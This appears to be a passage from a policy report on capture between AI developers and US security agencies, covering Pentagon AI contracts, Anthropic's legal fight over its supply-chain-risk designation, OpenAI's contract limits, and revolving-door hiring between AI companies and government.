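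Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth about military AI in March. On July 6 she wrote again, complaining that the department had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails" (Warren, 2026). She asked for the full text of all eight agreements and any changes proposed during the negotiations, and gave Hegseth two weeks to reply. She also asked whether the terms differed between companies, whether the department had offered others terms that it denied Anthropic, and how it compares the accuracy of different models.

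Her complaint is fair. A senator has to see what the contracts allow to judge whether the law needs changing, and the department can show classified passages to members of Congress without publishing them. She was also right to ask for proposed changes, since "minimal refusal rates" was one, according to OpenAI. She also noted that the department's announcement measured success only by how much people used AI. More than 1.3 million staff had used GenAI.mil, its portal for unclassified work, in five months. That is good for suppliers, but it doesn't measure whether the models give good answers.

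Warren also asked why the department had chosen Reflection, which had not yet publicly released a model, and whether any official had discussed the award with Donald Trump Jr. or people connected with him. Favoritism toward a politically connected company would be serious, but the questions in Warren's letter aren't evidence that it happened.

The department has a good argument for using several suppliers. Emil Michael, its technology chief, told reporters in September that it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model", Anthropic's. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports Michael's estimate that about 90% of the work had moved to other companies roughly six months after the department ordered the change. Michael has an interest in making the move look easy, but even by his account it was slow. During those months, the Pentagon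 still used Anthropic's models for some classified work while the two sides fought in court.

With several models on the same network, the department can leave a supplier much faster. Officials are therefore less likely to overlook a model's faults for lack of an alternative. But a company that wants to limit how the military uses its model is in a weaker position, because the department can give the work to a competitor with fewer objections. The arrangement protects against capture by companies better than against capture by agencies.

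### Whether the money could capture anyone

The $200 million ceiling on each agreement is the most the department could spend, not what it has paid. The official award notice, the Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), records that the department initially committed only $1,999,998 each to Anthropic and Google. It committed the same amount to AIQ Phase LLC, which is presumably xAI's contracting arm, although the notice doesn't mention xAI. OpenAI's award in June was identical. HigherGov's contract record, *HQ08832590012*, shows that the total committed to OpenAI was still about $2 million at the end of March 2026, after the department had extended the agreement by a year.

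These sums are tiny compared with the companies' revenue. The Express Tribune reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at $10 billion a year when it won its award. If the department had spent the full $200 million evenly over two years, it would have added about 1% to OpenAI's annual revenue. The $2 million the department had committed equals less than two hours of revenue at that rate. The record may not include money from other contracts, such as the $3.5 million one with US Cyber Command that the journalist Jack Poulson describes, but adding that money would barely change the comparison.

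So the 2025 payments alone seem unlikely to have given the Pentagon control over any company's research agenda. But a contract that is trivial for a company can be important to the people who manage that contract. RSA's reported deal with the NSA, for example, mattered a great deal to one division. A manager whose team exists to sell to the military may push harder for what the Pentagon wants than the company's revenue from it would justify. Companies also differ in how much they depend on the government. Because of its other government work, SpaceX has far more to lose than OpenAI if it displeases Washington, even if its AI contract is small.

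Future sales are a stronger motive. The 2025 prototypes led to the tools now on the classified networks, and the Pentagon's budget is close to a trillion dollars a year. OpenAI, at least, seems willing to give up revenue now to get its products used in government. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) announced an agreement that gives federal, state, local and tribal governments free licenses, which normally cost $15 per user per month, and half-price usage. At list price, a million free licenses would be worth $180 million a year, nearly the two-year ceiling of the Pentagon agreement. OpenAI says it wants public servants to have good tools, and that may be its only motive. But an agency that has built its daily work around a free product will find it harder to stop using the product or to be strict about its faults.

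## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on use

Of the four companies that won Pentagon AI contracts in 2025, only Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. The Defense Department responded by declaring the company a security risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged both findings, and so far it has won one case and lost the other. Emails, memos and an account of a private meeting became public through the lawsuits, so this dispute is much better documented than most dealings between AI companies and security agencies.

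### How the talks broke down

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic had already loosened its rules for the military. Its terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or block particular uses. While the limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

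In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause.

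Amodei met Hegseth on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said many other vendors to the department had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop anyone affiliated with the department from working with it, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

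The break came within days:

- On February 26, Amodei said publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.
- On the afternoon of February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and barred all military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".
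- On March 3, Hegseth signed the formal designation, which reached Anthropic the next day. That same morning Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."
- Later that week, the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

### What OpenAI agreed to

On February 27, OpenAI reached its own agreement to put models on the department's classified networks. The contract allows use for "all lawful purposes", essentially the wording Anthropic had rejected. But OpenAI said its technology would not be used for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

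The excerpts OpenAI published tied these limits to existing rules. For example, OpenAI's system could not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy required human control. Critics objected that the limits mostly repeated existing prohibitions. Their specific worry about surveillance was that US agencies can often buy Americans' location and browsing data without a warrant.

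On March 2, OpenAI announced stronger contract wording, which says the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", including tracking with commercially bought data. According to OpenAI, the department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use the service without a further change to the contract. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had rushed to announce the deal and that it had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

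Amodei had told staff in a memo that the safeguards OpenAI described were "safety theater". He apologized for the memo's tone after it leaked. OpenAI responded to such criticism by saying that it runs the models on its own cloud service, controls their safeguards and has employees with security clearances involved. It also said the contract refers to the law as it stood at signing, so a later change would not loosen the limits.

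This is stronger in one respect than what Anthropic had, because OpenAI has some technical means of enforcing its limits. However, the word "intentionally" leaves room for surveillance that officials describe as incidental. OpenAI says it could end the contract over a breach, but it would first have to find out about one, and the government has redacted the contract's section on oversight. The March wording is a real restriction on paper, but outsiders can't tell how well it works.

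### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth's designation relied on two statutes. One of them, a 2018 law, allows challenges only in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, as Lawfare explained when Anthropic filed its cases on March 9. Anthropic therefore went to a trial court in California to challenge the designation under the other statute, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders of February 27.

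| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense authorization act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Someone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its function |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
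| Decision | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Lawful by 2-1, September 25, 2026 |
| Result | The court vacated the designation | The exclusion stands while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

On March 26, Lin blocked all the measures before her, and in August she ruled against nearly all of them. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for public criticism, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond first. She also held that section 3252 covers hidden acts such as planting malicious code, not openly insisting on a contract term. Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

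The official justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote three days after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. In it, he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior mid-operation. The government stopped relying on that argument after Anthropic submitted evidence that it can't access a model once the military has installed it. The government then argued that the company might secretly tamper with a future version, but the department tests each new version and decides whether to install it. The department's regulations also required a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but it used one from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

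The D.C. Circuit was more deferential throughout. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in military procurement during a war.

In the September opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 law requires no bad motive and "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Because Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and the department can't keep using old versions forever, the company could "manipulate" the product to "deny" the military a function, even with noble intentions.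 The majority also held that any failure to give advance notice was harmless because Anthropic had later responded and Hegseth had rejected its arguments.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from nearby words such as "sabotage" and so covers only deceptive and subversive acts. At the May hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

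The difference between the statutes explains much of the split. The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. But the two courts disagree about motive. Lin found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial reason for the measures. The D.C. Circuit found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation. Michael's memo partly supports both findings. He wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and rose further when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Lin was also judging the orders of February 27, which attacked Anthropic's ideology and rhetoric, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion under the 2018 law.

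The majority's reading of "manipulate" would apply far beyond Anthropic, since every AI developer shapes its models through training. OpenAI's control over its safeguards seems to fit the definition at least as well as a limit that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce. If so, the law lets the defense secretary choose which developers to exclude, and he could base that choice on their willingness to accept the department's terms.

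On October 13, Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably grant the request. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

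### The case against a company veto

The government argues that a supplier's terms of service shouldn't forbid an operation that the law allows. Voters choose the president, and Congress makes the laws on surveillance and weapons, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. Anthropic may be right that surveillance law is out of date, but in that case Congress should change it.

A supplier's limits also have to be interpreted. "Mass surveillance" and "autonomous" have no settled definitions, and an officer in the middle of an operation can't wait for a company's lawyers. Michael said in a court declaration that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the department to call the company in real time if it needed an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted a say in operations beyond its usage limits, but an officer who had to call for an exception might not see much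 difference between enforcing those limits and having a say in operations.

The department also pointed to the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in it, and Michael wrote that this raised concern that the company might disable its software. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to the use. Still, a military that depends on one model has good reason to worry about such questions. The government argued in its brief, quoted by Law&Crime, that judges owe the most deference to predictions of this kind.

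If the military couldn't do without Claude, Anthropic's terms would in effect become public policy without a vote. That would be close to capture by a company, even if the policy were good. The department did depend on Claude, and was still using it for some classified work months after ordering its removal. But Anthropic had stated its limits openly, the department had worked under them since 2024, and nothing stopped it from hiring other suppliers. Anthropic also does not seem to have gained money or lighter oversight. It was therefore reasonable to worry that Anthropic had a veto over how the military used Claude, but adding suppliers would have dealt with that.

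The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If that is true, the limits would have barely restricted it in practice, and the dispute was mostly about who gets to set them.

### The case against punishing a refusal

Anthropic's supporters can accept nearly all of this. A buyer that dislikes a seller's terms can go elsewhere, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The California court agreed that the department was free to choose its vendors. Anthropic objects to what the government did beyond that.

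Trump's order covered every agency, including ones with no security role, such as the Federal Housing Finance Agency. Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's order.

The government's other actions make it harder to believe that officials feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, and Michael was still close to a deal the day after the designation. The government can partly answer that a product can be both essential and risky if its supplier might withhold it, and that a signed contract could have removed that risk. But its lawyers greatly weakened this argument when they told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract said. If a contract couldn't prevent sabotage, the department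 had little reason to keep seeking one.

By the test for capture by agencies, this was at least an attempt, since Hegseth threatened Anthropic, with a deadline, to make it drop limits on its product. The threat is documented, unlike the NSA's motive in the Dual_EC_DRBG case. But the department carried it out in public, and Anthropic did not give in. The courts are divided over whether the department acted lawfully. If the September ruling survives, the exclusion will have been harsh but authorized by Congress. Congress did not authorize Hegseth's order to the contractors.

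### Why one company's refusal is weak

A developer's refusal limits the Pentagon only if the Pentagon can't get a similar model elsewhere. Suppose four developers object to the same use. If all four refuse, the Pentagon has to accept the limit, do without the models or try to compel one of the developers. If one signs, the Pentagon can go ahead with the use, and the other three lose their contracts without having prevented it. Each developer knows this, so each has a reason to sign before the others do.

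Hegseth made the same point in his remark about other vendors, and OpenAI signed three days later. With eight companies in the May agreements, the department had little need for any one company's consent. Some of the eight may never have wanted limits, so their number isn't evidence that any of them yielded to pressure.

Competition doesn't always lead to weaker limits. OpenAI got written limits on the same two subjects, possibly because Anthropic's refusal had drawn attention to them and the department wanted to show it could reach a reasonable deal. OpenAI also said it had asked the department to offer the same terms to every company and that it opposed the designation of Anthropic. But a company that signs first can do little to help a rival afterward.

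AI developers could restore their bargaining power by jointly refusing to drop their limits on use, but competitors that agree on terms of sale risk breaking antitrust law. Employees have been freer to act together, and a group from OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities. A law that set the same limits for every military AI system would also solve the problem, because no supplier could then win business by dropping the limits.

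### How the threat reaches other companies

The designation affected companies that had no dispute with the department. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted it, worried about their association with the company. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Law firms advised military contractors to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. In a brief that Lin quoted, technology trade associations said that their members feared similar treatment without any prior "findings or process".

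Lin wrote that a public example works by deterring others, in this case presumably AI companies and defense contractors. Henderson thought Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling could make ordinary licensing terms dangerous for any vendor.

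The penalty also works better on weaker companies. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue, but it could still afford to fight in court. A small contractor that sells mostly to the government might have to give in before a judge heard its case.

### The limits of the department's power

Anthropic still hasn't accepted the all-lawful-uses clause. Judge Lin blocked the administration's measures 17 days after the company sued. The administration then removed the blocked supply-chain labels and allowed government employees and contractors to keep using Claude, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. Even before the injunction, the Justice Department had told Lin that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. In some cases, they could also use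 it to write software for national security systems, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

The government also still wanted Anthropic's products. In April, Anthropic briefed senior officials on its new Mythos model, and Amodei and the White House discussed working together. Lin cited news reports that the NSA, part of the Defense Department, was starting to deploy Mythos about a month after Hegseth had called the company's products a risk to the department's systems. The NSA may have judged that the benefits of finding software flaws outweighed the risk, or that the risk was small. Either way, the department could still need Anthropic's help while punishing the company.

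These limits protect Anthropic better than they would protect most companies, because it had money for lawyers and a product that agencies were reluctant to lose. They are also incomplete, because the D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves the department free to keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Lin's judgment doesn't require any agency to buy from Anthropic, and a court would have little to review if an official quietly chose another supplier to avoid trouble with Hegseth.

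## People who move between AI companies and security agencies

In late February 2026, as OpenAI settled its agreement with the Pentagon, Sasha Baker and Katrina Mulligan spoke at a company staff meeting. Both had been defense officials under President Biden and now handled national security for OpenAI. An unnamed source cited by Fortune (2026) said one of them told the staff why Anthropic's relations with the government had broken down.

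A former official can bring a company expertise, such as knowledge of how the Pentagon buys software. She may also bring access to former colleagues and a habit of seeing many questions as the agency does. People who move from companies into government can bring their own expertise, contacts and outlook. Even before a move, an official who hopes to work for a company may treat it leniently. Expertise is mostly harmless and often useful, so judging a move requires knowing what the person brought, which the job change alone doesn't show.

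### Former officials at AI companies

OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general, to its board in June 2024, four months after he stepped down as director of the NSA. Board members supervise the company's management, so he has more formal power than an adviser or a lobbyist. He joined the board's safety and security committee, where his knowledge of how states break into networks is useful. His outlook could also affect which NSA requests the board considers reasonable, but no public evidence shows that he has steered the company toward the agency's wishes.

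In November 2026 OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, who had resigned as secretary of the Army two months earlier. Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, quotes Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, who sees a trend of hiring prominent officials to strengthen the company's business with the government. As secretary, Driscoll had pushed the Pentagon to buy commercial software instead of commissioning custom software. OpenAI stood to gain from that policy, but so did much of the software industry.

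OpenAI says Driscoll will advise on how AI can strengthen security, with a focus on US allies. He will also help the company's teams "understand the operational needs of global national security institutions". He could therefore bring customers to OpenAI and draw its research toward military problems.

Anthropic set up a national security advisory council in 2025. Its members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA, and Roy Blunt, a former Republican senator. Members of such a council can offer advice and introductions but have no management role. Even with the council in place, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026.

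Other veterans have authority over a company's employees. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles, which involve watching its own staff. OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI.

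### Company people in government

In June 2025 the Army swore in four technology executives as part-time reserve officers with the rank of lieutenant colonel. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026) names them as Andrew Bosworth of Meta; Shyam Sankar of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the military; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, who had already left OpenAI.

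Bosworth, Sankar and Weil kept their company jobs, so any conflict of interest was immediate. They could learn what the Army wanted before their competitors did, and their companies might sell the Army what they advised it to buy. The Army said they would stay out of matters affecting their employers. OpenAI won its first Pentagon award three days after the ceremony, but a different office made the award and must have been negotiating it for some time, so the timing is very weak evidence of a connection.

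The Bulletin also lists senior civilians with industry ties. Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg cofounded a private equity firm that invests heavily in Pentagon contractors. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, came from the AI company Scale AI, and Army Under Secretary Michael Obadal came from Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. Responsible Statecraft's *Half of new Pentagon advisory board works for military industry* reports that the Pentagon put the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen on a board that advises it on strategy. The same administration had reportedly removed Collin Burns from CAISI because of his years at Anthropic, so it can't have objected to industry ties in general.

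Critics of the Biden White House complained that outside organizations paid some of its staff. The best-documented case is Ben Buchanan, an AI adviser on leave from Georgetown University. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Georgetown kept paying him and the government reimbursed the university every month, as the Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows.

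The complaint about Buchanan concerns who funded his research center. Nearly all of its money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also a major early investor in Anthropic. Buchanan then helped design limits on advanced chip exports to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, alleged in 2024 that AI companies were using staff like him to influence policy "from the inside". Buchanan says he followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

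Any influence Moskovitz's investment had on the chip rules is inferred. Many steps separate the two, and many people supported the rules on security grounds. The Examiner itself notes that donors often fund people who already agree with them.

Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had a more direct conflict of interest. Winters (2022), summarizing a Politico investigation, writes that Schmidt Futures indirectly paid people while they worked in the White House science office, including one who later became the office's chief of staff. Schmidt had large investments in AI companies. There was some oversight, since the office's lawyers urged another employee to withdraw from a fellowship that Schmidt Futures funded. The science office helps shape AI policy for the whole government, though it isn't a security agency.

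### What the trackers count

The Revolving Door Project, a progressive watchdog group, keeps a list of senior Biden officials who now work for AI companies or sit on their boards. The list, *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), had 98 names on August 3, 2026. The total is a poor measure of moves between security agencies and frontier AI companies because the officials come from across the executive branch and the employers include chipmakers, lobbying groups, consultancies and venture capital firms as well as developers.

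The Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) counts 22 former Biden officials at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and nine at Meta. Several worked on security, including Baker, Mulligan and three former National Security Council staffers at Anthropic.

These numbers have no baseline. A change of president puts many officials out of work at once, and AI companies were hiring quickly at the time. The Revolving Door Project acknowledges that the Trump administration may have pushed out some people who had planned to stay. The project aims to discourage the next Democratic administration from hiring these people back. It tracks people who shape Trump's AI policy separately, in its "AI Villains Tracker".

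*The defense revolving-door, Silicon Valley edition* (Mecklin 2026), published by the Bulletin, covers members and top staff of the House and Senate armed services committees between 2015 and 2025, and links them to more than 100 contractors, consultants and lobbyists. It leaves out everyone who worked at the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies. Responsible Statecraft's *31 ex-lawmakers, staffers joined military firms in past 10 years* counts 21 lawmakers and 10 committee staff among the people named.

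Responsible Statecraft mentions moves to several defense technology companies but none to a frontier AI company. Mike Gallagher, a former House member, became an executive at Palantir, and Christian Brose, once staff director of the Senate committee, is chief strategy officer at Anduril. In the most striking case, Chris Vieson, a former House committee staff director, sits on a national commission that is considering unmanned ships for the Navy and at the same time lobbies for a company that makes them.

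The Government Accountability Office found that the 14 largest defense contractors employed about 1,700 former senior defense officials in 2019, according to a speaker at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing. Nobody has published a comparable count for AI developers.

### Evidence from patents, lobbying and banking

Lists of people who moved between AI companies and security agencies can't show whether anyone did a favor. Economists have learned more about this question in fields where they can compare thousands of decisions or careers, but their results are mixed.

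In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied US patent examiners, some of whom leave to join law firms that file patent applications. Those who left had granted roughly 13% to 18% more patents to their future employers than they granted to other firms. Much of this leniency extended to other firms they might have wanted to join. The patents also attracted fewer citations later, which suggests that they were weaker and that the future employers had not just filed better applications. The results fit examiners doing favors for future employers much better than they fit firms hiring examiners for their expertise.

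*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, estimates how much lobbyists earn from political connections. It finds that when a US senator left office, the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for that senator fell by 24%, immediately and permanently, compared with lobbyists who had kept their connections. The drop was larger when the senator had been more powerful. A senator's departure doesn't change what a lobbyist knows about legislation, so clients must have been paying for the connection. But about three-quarters of the revenue remained, so they were paying for other things too, probably including expertise.

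By the same logic, Driscoll may have relatively little access to offer OpenAI. He reportedly left after clashing with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who still runs the department. Hiring him makes more sense if the company wanted his knowledge of the Army or his contacts abroad.

The best evidence for the more innocent explanation comes from banking. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) traces careers through a large collection of published résumés and compares them with enforcement actions in each state. More regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense, the opposite of what we would expect if they were trading leniency for jobs. This fits what the paper calls "regulatory schooling", in which banks hire regulators for their knowledge of the rules, which is worth most when the rules are strictly enforced.

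Schooling can do some harm because it gives regulators a reason to make rules complicated. The study measures flows of people rather than individual decisions, so it can't rule out that some regulators did favors. A later study by Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) looked at individual cases handled by 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission. It found more support for the idea that lawyers enforce harder to show off their skills, but also some signs of favors among those based in Washington.

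People probably respond to what future employers reward. A law firm that defends companies in court wants a formidable litigator, while a patent firm may prefer a friendly examiner. In AI, the decisions of most concern are which models need government review and when a company can release them. A few officials make these decisions in private and with a lot of discretion, so the process resembles patent examination more than litigation. This is only an analogy, though, and the officials may care much more about security than about their next job.

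### What US law restricts

US law mostly restricts what former officials may do for a new employer, and rarely stops them from taking the job. The main statute, section 207 of the federal criminal code, limits attempts to influence the government on someone else's behalf:

- A former official may never represent anyone on a specific matter, such as a contract, that he worked on personally and substantially.
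- For two years, the same applies to matters that were pending under his responsibility in his last year, even if he never touched them.
- Senior officials may not lobby their former department on any subject for one year. For cabinet secretaries the period is two years, and it also covers top appointees in other departments.

Congress has added limits for the Defense Department. Section 1045 of the defense authorization act for 2018 bars three- and four-star officers and civilians of equivalent rank from lobbying the department for two years after they leave, and one- and two-star officers and their civilian equivalents for one year. Unlike section 207, the ban covers work behind the scenes, such as planning a colleague's meeting. Under a 2008 law, senior officials who worked on large purchases must get a written ethics opinion before accepting pay from a contractor within two years of leaving.

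The Procurement Integrity Act comes closest to an employment ban. An official who personally decided to award a company more than $10 million can't accept pay from that company for a year. Congress has applied the act to prototype agreements, so it also covers the Pentagon's 2025 deals with four AI companies.

Recusal rules require officials to stay out of matters that affect a company in which they own stock or with which they are discussing a job. New officials normally also have to stay out of matters involving a former employer for a year, unless an ethics officer allows it. A 2021 law made the recusal rules stricter for the Defense Department. Biden's appointees had also signed a pledge that extended some of the limits on what officials can do after leaving government, but Trump revoked it in January 2025.

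### A former Army secretary's first two years

Suppose an Army secretary resigns in September and joins an AI company in November. He took no part in choosing the company for any contract, so he can legally accept the job once he has his ethics opinion. A service secretary ranks just below the cabinet, so he is under a one-year ban from section 207. The ban covers the whole Defense Department, including the NSA, because he was a top presidential appointee. The two-year version of section 1045 should also apply, because he outranked every general.

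| Task for the company | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Explain to engineers what the Army needs | Yes, without using classified or other protected information | Yes, on the same condition |
| Recommend a new product to an Army colonel | No | Usually yes |
| Ask a general or a top Pentagon appointee to buy it | No | No |
| Prepare a colleague for that meeting | No | No |
| Lobby Congress for a larger military AI budget | Yes | Yes |
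| Sell the product to an allied government | Yes, but he may not help that government influence a US decision | Yes |
| Represent the company on a contract he worked on as secretary | No | No, and never afterward |

He can approach the colonel in the second year because section 1045 covers contacts only with generals, admirals and senior or political appointees. He would still have to avoid any Army contract that was pending in his last year in office. Section 207 also exempts purely scientific or technological information if the agency has approved procedures for receiving it. That could help an AI company, since the line between explaining a model and promoting it isn't always clear. After the first year, he could answer a general's specific questions in writing, because those answers don't count as lobbying.

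OpenAI's description of Driscoll's job emphasizes allies and advising the company's own teams, which fits within these limits. Nothing public suggests that he has broken them. Nakasone stepped down in early 2024, so his waiting periods have presumably ended, leaving only the permanent ban on matters he worked on himself.

The waiting periods limit former officials' access, which the lobbying study showed to be valuable. They do much less to prevent favors that officials do before leaving. Officials have to recuse themselves once they start discussing a job, but the patent examiners seem to have favored firms that never hired them. It would be hard to write a recusal rule that covers officials who hope for a job but haven't discussed one.

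The Pentagon wants Congress to use the 2027 defense bill to loosen section 1045. The proposal would end the one-year ban for one- and two-star officers, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *Pentagon Wants To Make Military-Industrial Complex’s Revolving Door Spin Even Faster*. Responsible Statecraft's *DoD wants to water down curbs to let ex-officials lobby more* says it would also weaken the two-year ban. One argument for looser rules is that strict ones discourage good people from working in government. Congress took this argument seriously enough to require a study of how four ethics laws affect the department's recruitment and its ability to detect misconduct. The Institute for Defense Analyses carried out the study.

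### Why companies hire intelligence veterans

Foreign intelligence services have good reasons to target AI companies. A stolen frontier model would save a rival state years of work and billions of dollars, and the thief could remove its safeguards. Before going public, Anthropic said in a filing that people had tried to get jobs at the company under false identities and that it expected more attempts. It also warned that foreign states could pressure employees after they joined. Constantin mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room and a Russian charged with stalking Palantir staff.

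Most software engineers don't know how to spot a hidden microphone or a colleague recruited as a spy, and most people who do learned it in government. A company that refused to hire these people would be easier to steal from, and the public has an interest in preventing such theft, whatever it thinks of the company.

Veterans can also help a company resist pressure from an agency. A former CIA deputy director may know whether an intelligence official's warning sounds plausible, who else to ask, and whether the official has legal authority for his request. If RSA had employed someone who knew the NSA well and was willing to question it, that person might have asked why the agency cared so much about a slow random-number generator.

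But the same person might have vouched for the agency instead. The risk is greater in teams that watch employees, because they can see messages and movements across the company. A team set up to catch spies could also identify an engineer who talks to a journalist about a military contract, or one who organizes support for a rival's lawsuit (employees of OpenAI and Google did this for Anthropic). Its members could also pass information about colleagues to their former agency without a warrant. No public evidence suggests this has happened at Anthropic or OpenAI. Outsiders would find it reassuring to know who receives these teams' reports, and when the companies share them with the government.

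### What nobody has measured for AI

No published study has tested whether officials treated an AI company more leniently before joining it, or whether AI companies win more contracts or get easier reviews after hiring former officials. Research on the revolving door is mostly about what companies gain, and it seems nobody has measured whether a company changes its research or products to suit an agency after hiring that agency's staff.

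Researchers could do some of this with public records. They could compare military AI awards made by officials who later joined the winning company with awards made by those officials' colleagues. Two Army leaders with ties to the technology industry left in 2026, so researchers could also copy the study of lobbyists. General Randy George, who swore in the four executives, lost his post in April, and Driscoll resigned in September. If personal connections mattered, Palantir and the other executives' companies might have won less Army work after they left than similar suppliers did.

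Even so, two departures are a tiny sample, and the patent study could draw on far more decisions than the Pentagon has ever made about frontier AI. The decisions that matter most for capture, such as those on reviews under the June order, are also mostly secret, so a researcher with all the career histories would still have few decisions to compare them with.

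## Institutional designs that resist capture in both directions

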